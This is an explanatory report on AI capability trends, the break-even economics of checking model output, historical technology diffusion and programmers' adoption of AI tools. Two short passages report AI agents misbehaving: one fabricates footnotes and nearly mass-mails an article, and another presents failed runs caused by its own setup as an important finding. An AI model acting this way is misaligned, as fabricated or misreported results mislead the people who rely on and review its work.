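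Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities when it compared eight kinds of curve on the ECI, METR's horizons, a mathematics index and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to earlier data and tested how well the curve predicted later scores, up to six months ahead in the main comparison. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to all other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

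In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the figures to 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Reasoning models cannot fully explain the faster progress in 2024, however, because non-reasoning models also sped up. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 6.7 points in the six and a half months to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of about 12 points a year, which is nearly as fast as reasoning models later improved. METR's time horizons and SWE-bench scores also rose faster over this period, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for much of the acceleration in both.

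One explanation is that GPT-4 was ahead of the trend when it came out and other companies needed a year to catch up. That would make the slow year look slower, and the fast year faster, than the underlying progress. The slow year may also be partly a measurement error, since GPT-4's score has an uncertainty interval of more than nine points and the version OpenAI released three months later scored four points lower. But the catching up would have ended by 2025, and the record kept rising at 14 points a year until at least June 2026.

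### Other explanations for the speed-up

Progress may have accelerated smoothly, with no particular turning point. Epoch AI's first test did not include this possibility, but the 2026 comparison did, and several smoothly accelerating curves predicted later scores almost as well as the separate lines for reasoning models. Progress on these measures therefore fairly clearly sped up, but it is much less clear that it did so at a particular moment. A single exponential with a constant growth rate has also become harder to defend for METR's horizons, although in March 2025 Kwa and colleagues still found that it fit much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots towards infinity.

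The speed-up could also reflect what the benchmarks contain. The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's tasks lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Companies worked hard on these skills, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML fits this explanation because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not trained for. However, its data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break.

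METR's scale also distorts the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of the 2024 models fell almost exactly within this easier range. Their sixfold gain in eight months probably took less improvement in ability than it appears to, while the slightly larger gain of 2025 took more.

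Higher spending per task explains some of the rise, but results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest it explains only a small part of the rise in software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had three times the horizon of Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price per token.

On balance, progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024, to perhaps 1.5 to 2 times its earlier rate. For programmers, the change began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, before any reasoning model was on sale. There is too little evidence to say whether the same happened in other kinds of professional work.

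### Where the measures stand in late 2026

The models of 2024 are now far behind the newest ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, scored 146 on the ECI in March 2026, above o1's 143. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 that June. In November Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the pace of improvement at 14 points a year.

METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the horizons of the latest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that even the new set had few tasks the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking that number literally because its 95% interval ran from 5 hours to 66. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could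 not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

Progress may have sped up again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times). Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's models also rose faster, by about 13 points a year up to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI at the start of the faster period, so part of its gain was catching up, and the highest score across all companies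 stayed close to its linear trend.

Models' time horizons are also much longer on benchmarks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR has measured, but some already existed in 2024, because METR's tasks are self-contained with clear instructions, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. Programmers could expect o1 to fail more than half the time on a forty-minute job from the middle of a real project.

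## When an imperfect model becomes worth using

A model that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money if someone can spot the failures cheaply and redo the work. Whether it does depends on the cost of having a person do the task (h), the cost of having the model attempt it (m), the cost of checking the result (v), and the probability that the model succeeds (p).

### The break-even success rate

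Suppose an employee has the model try once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the model failed. The expected cost is

m + v + (1 − p) × h

Without the model, the cost is h. The model therefore pays when

m + v < p × h

or, put another way, when its success rate is above (m + v) ÷ h. Take a task that needs an hour from someone who earns $60 an hour, so that h is $60. The required success rates are:

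| Cost of checking | Model costs $5 | Model costs $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (15 minutes) | 33% | 25% |
| $45 (45 minutes) | 83% | 75% |

A hundredfold fall in the model's price lowers the required success rate by only eight percentage points, while cutting the time spent checking its work from 45 minutes to 15 lowers it by fifty. Once the model costs a few cents, the required rate is almost exactly v ÷ h, the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it.

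The length of the check also affects how much a good model saves. At a success rate of 80%, the five-cent model saves $33 per task with the short check and $3 with the long one.

Price matters more where wages are low. For someone who earns $10 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $2.50, so a $5 model would have to succeed 75% of the time to be worth using, and a five-cent model just over 25%. Price can also matter for high-end models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an industry newsletter article, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs too much for many tasks.

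### Leaving out the check

If nobody checks the work, every failure has consequences. With L as the loss from an unnoticed error, the model pays when

m + (1 − p) × L < h

If an error costs $6,000 and a person would never make it, the five-cent model must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using. If people made that error once in a hundred tasks, the threshold would fall to 98%.

Checking a model's work can still save money after the model becomes worth using. At a success rate of 99.5%, using the model without checking costs about $30 per task, nearly all of it expected losses. Adding the 15-minute check lowers the cost to about $15. If the check catches every error, it is worth paying for until the model succeeds about 99.75% of the time.

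A model can be much less accurate and still be worth using where mistakes cost little. If it costs 30 cents to have a person sort a customer's email, and a misdirected email wastes a dollar of staff time, a nearly free model needs to be right only 70% of the time. Checking the model's choice would take about as long as sorting the email, so the options are to use the model without checking or to keep people doing the work.

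### Why assistants spread before unattended agents

A coding assistant's suggestions are unusually quick to check because the programmer already has the surrounding code in mind. Suppose it suggests a few lines that would take a minute to write and five seconds to read. A bad suggestion wastes only those five seconds, so if the assistant costs almost nothing to run, it is worth using when more than one suggestion in twelve is right. GPT-4 solved 67% of the short programming problems in HumanEval in March 2023, so models were probably good enough for this use by then at the latest.

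A coding agent might return several hundred lines of code after working alone on a half-day task. The reviewer then has to work out what the agent did and why, which takes up a larger share of the time saved than it would on a shorter task. The agent is also less likely to succeed at a longer task. Automatic tests reduce the work of checking code, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

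If an agent can act without approval, its mistakes may be impossible to undo. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher tried to have an agent move an article onto the newsletter platform Substack. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The same model can therefore be well worth using as an assistant but not unattended. Agents' measured reliability on long tasks is well below 99%, which is enough to explain much of why programmers adopted assistants before agents, without assuming that anyone was slow to adopt.

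### Missed errors, learning and liability

The calculation for checked work assumes that the check catches every failure. If it instead misses one in ten, and each missed error costs $6,000, an average failure costs 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $6,000 = $654. The success rate required with a $15 check then rises from 25% to 93%. Where errors are expensive, the quality of the check can matter more than its cost. In surveys by Zhou and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers, which suggests that missing one error in ten is not a pessimistic assumption.

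Learning to use a model also takes time. If an employee spends 20 hours finding out which tasks a model can do and how to instruct it, that costs $1,200 at $60 an hour. If the model then saves $33 per task, the employee needs to complete 37 tasks to recover the cost. That takes under two months for someone who does the task every working day, but about three years for someone who does it once a month. Two people with the same job title could therefore reasonably start using the same model years apart.

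Liability can stop the cost of checking from falling. If the law, an insurer or a client requires a qualified person to sign off on documents, someone has to read each one, however reliable the model becomes. An employee who would take the blame for an error may also demand a higher success rate than is best for the employer, who gets most of the saving.

These omitted factors mostly delay use, but another makes models worth using sooner. Some work is worth doing, but not at the price of a person's time. Suppose a translated help page is worth $10 to a company and a translator charges $60, so the company leaves it untranslated. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and the company discards the failures, the average attempt is worth $8. A five-cent model is then worth using if checking costs less than $7.95, and a $5 model only if checking costs less than $3. Cheaper models make the most difference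 to work like this, which a comparison with existing jobs leaves out.

### The cost of one correct answer

Instead of doing a failed task by hand, an employee can have the model try again. If each try is independent, one success takes 1 ÷ p tries on average and costs (m + v) ÷ p. That is less than h under the same condition as before, so retrying does not reduce the success rate a model needs to be worth using. Once a model meets that condition, though, retrying until it succeeds saves more than having a person take over after one failure. With a 50% success rate, a $15 check and the five-cent model, the average cost is $45 if a person takes over after one failure and $30 if the model keeps trying. Retrying saves less in practice because agents often fail the same task repeatedly.

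Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a similar measure that leaves out checking:

cost-of-pass = cost of one try ÷ chance of success

They ran ten models, released between May 2024 and early 2025, eight times on each question from six benchmarks. For each question they then took the cheapest option, which could be hiring an expert. They put the expert's fee at $20 for a problem from the AIME mathematics exam and $58 for a GPQA Diamond question. These are some of their results on AIME:

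| Model | Cost per try | Success rate | Expected cost per problem, with an expert available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.0006 | 15% | $14.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.01 | 15% | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.52 | 73% | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.02 | 77% | $2.03 |

One try with o1 cost over 900 times as much as one with GPT-4o mini, but the expected cost of a solved problem was four-fifths lower with o1. With GPT-4o mini, that expected cost was $14.67, almost all of it the expert's fee for the 73% of problems that the model never solved. On two-digit addition, where even small models were usually right, the smallest models were the best value.

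Over the period, the lowest expected cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about every 7.1 months on AIME. These rates apply only to the part of the cost above a fitted minimum. Since expert fees are so much larger than token costs, most of the fall must have come from models solving more problems rather than from cheaper tokens.

Erol and colleagues show that leaving out the cost of checking answers can give absurd results. They told a small model to guess at random on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions. By their measure, a correct answer from guessing cost about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 when o1 and an expert were available. But nobody could tell which guesses were right. If checking each answer cost $15, a correct one would cost about $60 from guessing and $21 from o1, assuming that each model's success rate was the same on every question.

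Checking would also change their result for customer service. On 16 tasks from τ-bench, they estimated that a human agent costs $2.06 per task, based on six minutes' work. With GPT-4o available, the expected cost fell to $1.22, a saving of 84 cents. A three-minute check by a colleague on the same wage would cost $1.03, more than the saving. By January 2025, choosing the best model for each task would have saved $1.33 per task, or 30 cents after paying for one such check.

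Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, never lowered the cost-of-pass. Their formula practically guarantees this, because three tries cost three times as much as one and at most triple the chance that any of them is right. But voting can save money when failures use up people's time. If two extra tries cost ten cents and raise the success rate on the $60 task from 80% to 85%, they save $3 of rework on average.

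### Tests on real work

Benchmarks made of exam questions give little idea of p for a professional task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark intended to give a better estimate. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with tasks based on the work of professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. The paper reports that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished work, and that performance was improving roughly linearly.

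Patwardhan and colleagues judged the savings by comparing models under human oversight with experts working alone, because review and rework take up much of the time a model saves. Under the break-even formula, if half of a model's output is usable and checking takes a third as long as doing the work, the user saves only a sixth of the original cost, even if the model is instant and free. If checking that output takes more than half as long as doing the work, the user loses money. Giving the models more context improved their results on GDPval, but someone may have to spend time writing that context.

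By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects were still muted. Epoch AI attributed this gap to the need for benchmark tasks to be tidy and self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, supports that explanation. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. At the later rate, trying the agent first on a $600 project saves money only if running it and judging the result cost less than $95 in total.

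Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

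In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer models in its title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A score of 65% on such a test does not mean the model has a 65% chance of success. If none of its outputs are usable without repair, p is zero, and the model is worth using only if checking and repairing its draft costs less than doing the task from scratch. On the $60 task, a draft that needs a $15 check and $30 of repairs still saves $15. But repairs can easily cost more. In Epoch AI's February test, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds, and still found so many small errors that rewriting it seemed easier.

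Some errors also take an expert to find. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the write-up could have believed this finding.

Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates this step. That success rate is high enough because an employee can usually see at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable.

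### Why each job has its own date

METR's curve of success against task length can also give a rough date for when a task crossed its threshold. The 50% time horizon that a model needs is

required horizon = task length × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. For GPT-5, METR's horizons at 50% and 80% success imply that 1/β is about 1.23. Applying that value to the one-hour, $60 task, if it is a programming task like METR's, gives these dates:

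| How the work is used | Success rate needed | Horizon needed | First model to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 check, model costs $0.05 | 25% | 16 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
| $15 check, model costs $5 | 33% | 26 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version, October 2024 |
| $45 check, model costs $0.05 | 75% | 3.9 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
| $45 check, model costs $5 | 83% | 7.2 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
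| No check, errors cost $6,000 | 99% | about 280 hours | None measured |

Tripling the cost of the check delays the threshold by about seventeen months, while making the model a hundred times as expensive delays it by three or four. The dates are rough because the curve's steepness differs between models and the early horizons could be wrong by a factor of two. They are also probably too early for most real projects, which are messier than METR's tasks.

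Thresholds differ between tasks even within one person's job. In February 2026 the researcher at Epoch AI estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each of three of his tasks acceptably. His answers were late 2027 for rebuilding an interactive website, mid-2028 for moving a finished article online, and around the end of 2028 for writing one. Moving the article is tedious work that needs little expertise, yet he expected AI to be able to rebuild the website sooner.

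A profession's adoption lag therefore depends on the kind of use. If most programmers were using AI in mid-2025, the lag was more than two years for short suggestions and about one year for hour-long tasks with a quick review. Models may still not be worth using for unattended work where errors are expensive.

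## How long earlier technologies took to spread through working life

An adoption lag of one or two years is short or long only in comparison with earlier tools. Hybrid corn took over the fastest-adopting American farm districts within about four years of good seed going on sale. Electric motors took more than thirty years to become the main source of power in American factories. Part of the difference arises because the count for corn starts with a product that was already profitable, while the count for motors starts with the first installation. Most of the rest comes from what buyers had to replace or learn.

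### The S-shaped curve

A few people try a new tool early, many follow once they have seen it work, and growth slows when most of those who would benefit already have it. On a chart, the share of users over time looks like a stretched S. Economists usually describe it with the logistic curve:

share at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops, b is the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Use takes 2.2 ÷ b years to grow from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, and many studies treat the date when it reaches 10% of the ceiling as the start.

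To estimate the curve, researchers rearrange it:

ln(share ÷ (K − share)) = b × (t − t₀)

With the right K, the left side plotted against time is a straight line with slope b. K is hard to choose early on. Suppose 5% of a profession uses a tool after one year and 10% after two. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve predicts 19% in year three and half the profession by year five. With a ceiling of 30%, it predicts 17% in year three and never reaches half. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish 17% from 19%, so early figures are a poor guide to how far a tool will eventually spread.

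### Hybrid corn and the date when it became useful

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing selected lines of the plant, yields more than the open-pollinated seed farmers used before. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the seed's spread in each American state and crop reporting district, then asked why the start dates, speeds and ceilings differed.

Profit explained much of the variation in all three. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that was already good. A farm harvesting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre, while one harvesting 20 gained only 3 or 4. Farmers in the Corn Belt, who had high yields, switched fastest. On Griliches's scale, a speed of 1.00 means hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four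 years, and 0.5 means they took eight. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%. The dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at 30% to 60%, because hybrids were profitable there only on the better or irrigated land.

The start dates are the most useful data for measuring a lag. Some districts in Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, and some in Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers started later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Measuring the lag from the first sales in Iowa would include years when Southern farmers had no hybrids worth buying.

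Griliches took the 10% date as the date when good seed became available. He checked it against yield tests and other records of when hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in each place, and found a rank correlation of 0.93. The tests matter because they date the seed's usefulness without relying on how many farmers had switched. Treating a tool as useful only once people have bought it is circular and makes every lag look short. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the dates, so the 10% dates could all be a few years late.

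Farmers whose land was ill-suited to corn often had little money, so poverty or lack of schooling might explain the differences in adoption that Griliches attributed to profit. He conceded that these explanations are hard to separate, but pointed out that farmers on the western fringe of the Corn Belt were slow to switch without being especially poor.

A fixed curve also leaves out improvements in the product. Griliches later described time in his logistic as "essentially exogenous", meaning that use rises in the equation simply because years pass. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson 1991) used a model in which the ceiling could move, the technology could change and farmers could stop using it. This model fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better than the fixed curve did. It is also the more natural choice for AI models, because companies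 replace them several times a year.

### Software that firms bought and did not use

Programmers were slow to adopt new methods in the past. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) traced how software technologies went from first idea to wide use. Pfleeger (1998) lists its cases, which include the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 programming language, structured programming, cost models and formal verification. The process starts with basic research and forming a concept. Developers then build and extend early versions and try them on real problems before outside users do the same. In the last stage, popularisation, the technology spreads through the profession.

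Redwine and Riddle concluded that developing a software technology and bringing it into wide use generally takes 15 to 20 years. *Software's Chronic Crisis*, a 1994 Scientific American article, gives 18 years as the typical time for a research innovation to become a standard programming technique. Much of that time passes before anyone can buy a finished product, so the figure reflects invention as much as adoption.

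Adoption depended on more than availability. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) judged that programmers ignored the field's recent lessons about half the time. He blamed gaps in education, resistance to disciplined methods and the speed of technical change, among other causes.

Firms may not use the technology they buy. Fichman and Kemerer's *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999) coined the term "assimilation gap" for the distance between the curve of firms that have acquired a technology and the curve of firms that have deployed it. Suppose both curves have a speed of 1.00 and a ceiling of 100%, but deployment runs three years behind. When 88% of firms have acquired the technology, only 27% have deployed it, so sales figures would greatly overstate its use.

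Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap between acquiring and using three kinds of software tool. The gap was moderate but statistically significant for relational databases, which store information in linked tables, and for fourth-generation languages, which let people write business programs with fewer instructions. It was "very pronounced" for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help programmers design and build systems, and which many firms owned but did not use.

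Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, suggested that some firms left the tools unused because they had misjudged how long staff would need to learn them and how that would affect productivity in the meantime. Fichman and Kemerer (1997), in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, studied 608 IT organisations and described the burden of learning as a "knowledge barrier" to new programming methods.

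The gap between buying a tool and using it may narrow over time. *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap* (Mithani and Ravichandran, 2010) simulates how this could happen. In the simulation, the gap first widens as firms copy each other's purchases, then narrows as knowledge spreads from the firms that have made the tool work. It peaks later for harder tools. The simulated firms behave as the modellers assume, so this is a plausible account rather than evidence about real firms.

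### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Some technologies work for decades before most buyers have good reason to switch to them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in a factory to about 1883. The economic historian Paul David drew wide attention to the slow change that followed in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1900, motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, according to David's figures as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The share had passed 50% by 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

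A logistic curve that passes through 5% in 1900 and 78% in 1929 has a speed of about 0.15. At that speed, going from 12% to 88% takes 27 years, compared with four years for corn, which had a speed of 1.00.

Electric motors were worth the money early on for some users, such as printers and clothing makers, who wanted clean power and steady speed. By 1891, engineers knew that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large plants still did better with a large steam engine.

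Those plants were also built around steam. One engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to rows of machines below. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. With a motor on every machine, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one department without stopping the others, though they usually needed a new factory to get all of these benefits.

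David and Wright give the cost of replacing serviceable plants as the main reason factories were slow to adopt electricity before the 1920s. Suppose an old steam plant costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric one costs $75,000 to run plus $40,000 a year to pay for the building and machines. An owner whose steam plant still works will keep it until it wears out, because $100,000 is less than $115,000. A firm that has to build anyway, and would pay the same $40,000 for a steam plant, saves $25,000 a year by choosing electricity.

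Cheaper electricity and higher wages also contributed to the final rush to electrify factories. Utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, as large central power stations replaced generators in individual plants. Hourly industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in about a decade, largely because mass immigration from Europe ended, and the higher wages gave firms more reason to reorganise work. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year.

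### When the benefits show up in the statistics

A firm can use a technology for years before its output shows much gain. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how official statistics add to the delay. Suppose a company moves ten of its hundred employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around new software. Output falls by about 10%, and statisticians record a fall in productivity because they count a new machine as an investment but not the redesign. Some years later output rises with no recorded investment to explain it, so measured productivity rises by more than it should. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

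After correcting for such hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper gives 11.3% for the end of 2004. By this measure, official growth between the two dates was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low. The correction depends on their estimate of investments that nobody records directly. If that estimate is roughly right, weak productivity figures in a technology's first years are poor evidence that people are not using it.

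### Lags between countries

The longest lags in the literature are for adoption by whole countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The version published in 2010 lowered this to 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, which adds newer information and energy technologies, gives 41 years and finds that lags have shortened over time.

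These figures measure when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) describes the method, which relies on one common curve that fits most countries once researchers shift it sideways and up or down. The sideways shift measures the delay in arrival, and the vertical shift measures how intensively a country uses the technology. Developing economies averaged about half the intensity of advanced ones.

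*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* notes that the number of adopters follows a logistic S-curve, but measures that include how much people use a technology, such as the number of telephone calls, do not. The number of people who use AI may therefore level off while their use of it keeps growing.

### What carries over to software delivered online

Customers can start using software delivered over the internet without a new building, the requirement that held back electric motors longest. They can subscribe for a month and cancel, and they lose little by keeping their old way of working as a fallback. Developers also don't have to make a separate version for each region before anyone there can start, as breeders did with hybrid corn, although some professions may need a model connected to their own records and tools.

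AI tools are also cheaper and faster to try than hybrid corn was. Almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole crop with hybrid seed the first time, and each trial took a season. At a speed of 1.00, hybrid corn's share therefore rose from 12% to 88% in about four harvests. A programmer can judge several suggestions from a coding assistant in an hour. Griliches argued that people need less time to notice a large gain than a small one, and quick trials should shorten that time further.

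AI tools, particularly agents, can also require the learning and reorganising that slowed the adoption of CASE tools. An assistant that suggests a line of code fits into existing work, so a firm can buy it and start using it in the same week. An agent that works alone for hours needs someone to describe the job, give it access to systems and check the result, and a firm may have to rearrange several people's work to benefit. Agents are therefore more like CASE tools, and a wide gap between licences bought and licences used would not be surprising.

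Frequent releases can both speed up and slow down adoption. Customers get improvements without buying anything new, which can bring more jobs over their thresholds and raise the ceiling. But what staff have learned about one model's weaknesses may be wrong for the next, and a firm facing a large one-off cost may be better off waiting. If connecting a model to the firm's records costs $100,000 now and would cost $40,000 with a better model in six months, waiting saves $60,000 and is the right choice unless the connection would earn more than that in the meantime.

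### A baseline for AI

The same technology can have a lag of two years or twenty, depending on where the count begins. The midpoint in the corn rows below assumes a district that reached 10% adoption in 1936, with a speed of 1.00 and a ceiling near 100%.

| Technology | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Double-cross breeding method, 1918 | Half of acreage, about 1938 | 20 |
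| Hybrid corn | First large-scale sales, early 1930s | Half of acreage, about 1938 | 5–8 |
| Hybrid corn | 10% of acreage, 1936 | Half of acreage, about 1938 | 2 |
| Factory motors | First use, about 1883 | Half of power, about 1919 | 36 |
| Factory motors | Cheaper grid power, 1914–1917 | Nearly 80% of power, 1929 | 12–15 |
| Software technologies | First research | Wide professional use | 15–20 |
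| 15 technologies | Invention | Arrival in the average country | 47 |

Hybrid corn is the best guide for a tool that people can try cheaply and that needs no new equipment. It took 2.2 years to go from 10% to half of its eventual use where the adoption speed was 1.00, and 4.4 years where it was 0.5. If hybrids were already worth planting when they had reached only 1%, the times from that point are 4.6 and 9.2 years. A reasonable baseline is therefore two to nine years from when a tool becomes useful to when it reaches half its eventual use, with shorter times where the gain is large. The history of electric motors suggests ten years or more where firms have to reorganize their work.

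Short coding suggestions were probably worth using by March 2023 at the latest, so by the corn baseline they would reach half of their eventual use between early 2025 and 2032. The forecast is later if we count from invention. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years would put wide professional use between 2032 and 2037. Heavy use in 2025 would be surprisingly fast by that forecast, but only quick, and not unheard of, when counting from 2023.

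The corn figures also measure the share of acreage planted with hybrids, which corresponds to a share of output. Farmers usually started with a small part of their land, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was much higher than the share of corn that was hybrid. A fair comparison would use the share of work done with AI. Using the share of people who have ever tried AI would make it seem to spread faster than hybrid corn even if both had spread at the same speed.

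## How fast programmers took up AI assistants and agents

By mid-2025, about half of professional programmers said they used AI tools every day. At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, and programmers have taken them up faster than they took up assistants. The adoption lag ranges from four months to four years, depending on the measure of use and the threshold date.

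### What surveys, code and company records can show

Surveys can cover every kind of use, including chatbot questions that leave no trace in the finished code, but their results depend heavily on who answers. In 2023, 44% of respondents to the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, said they used AI tools (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reported 92% from its own survey that year (Khosravani and Mockus, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026). Some programmers may also understate their use to avoid being judged, and few could say what share of their code AI writes.

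Researchers can estimate that share by searching the code. Programmers save their changes to a project in batches called commits. A coding agent often marks the commits it helped with, for instance by adding itself as a co-author, and may leave a configuration file in the project. An assistant that completes a line of code usually does neither.

Coding agents' work is easy to undercount. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million code repositories, the folders that hold software projects, and combined several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up to late 2025. The usual method, searching for the agent's own account, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Other researchers count pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits,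 but searching commits misses nearly all use of OpenAI's agent Codex.

Users can also turn signatures off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of its code editor, so the number of signed commits can change even when use of Copilot does not. They also describe a dispute that nobody could settle, over commits that carried no signature. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected 8,770 lines of new code as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said he or she had used AI only to complete lines.

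*Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked how many keen users of AI tools leave visible traces. Among 50 GitHub users whose public profiles mentioned AI agents or "vibe coding" (programming by describing the result in plain language), it found traces of AI tools for only 32.

Searching for the names of tools, by contrast, overcounts their use. *Developers and Generative AI* (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) found 1.18 million commits, pull requests and issue reports that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot. Only 35,572 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, little-known projects and text that did not suggest the programmer had used the tool. Many of the removed mentions came from people building products on top of ChatGPT.

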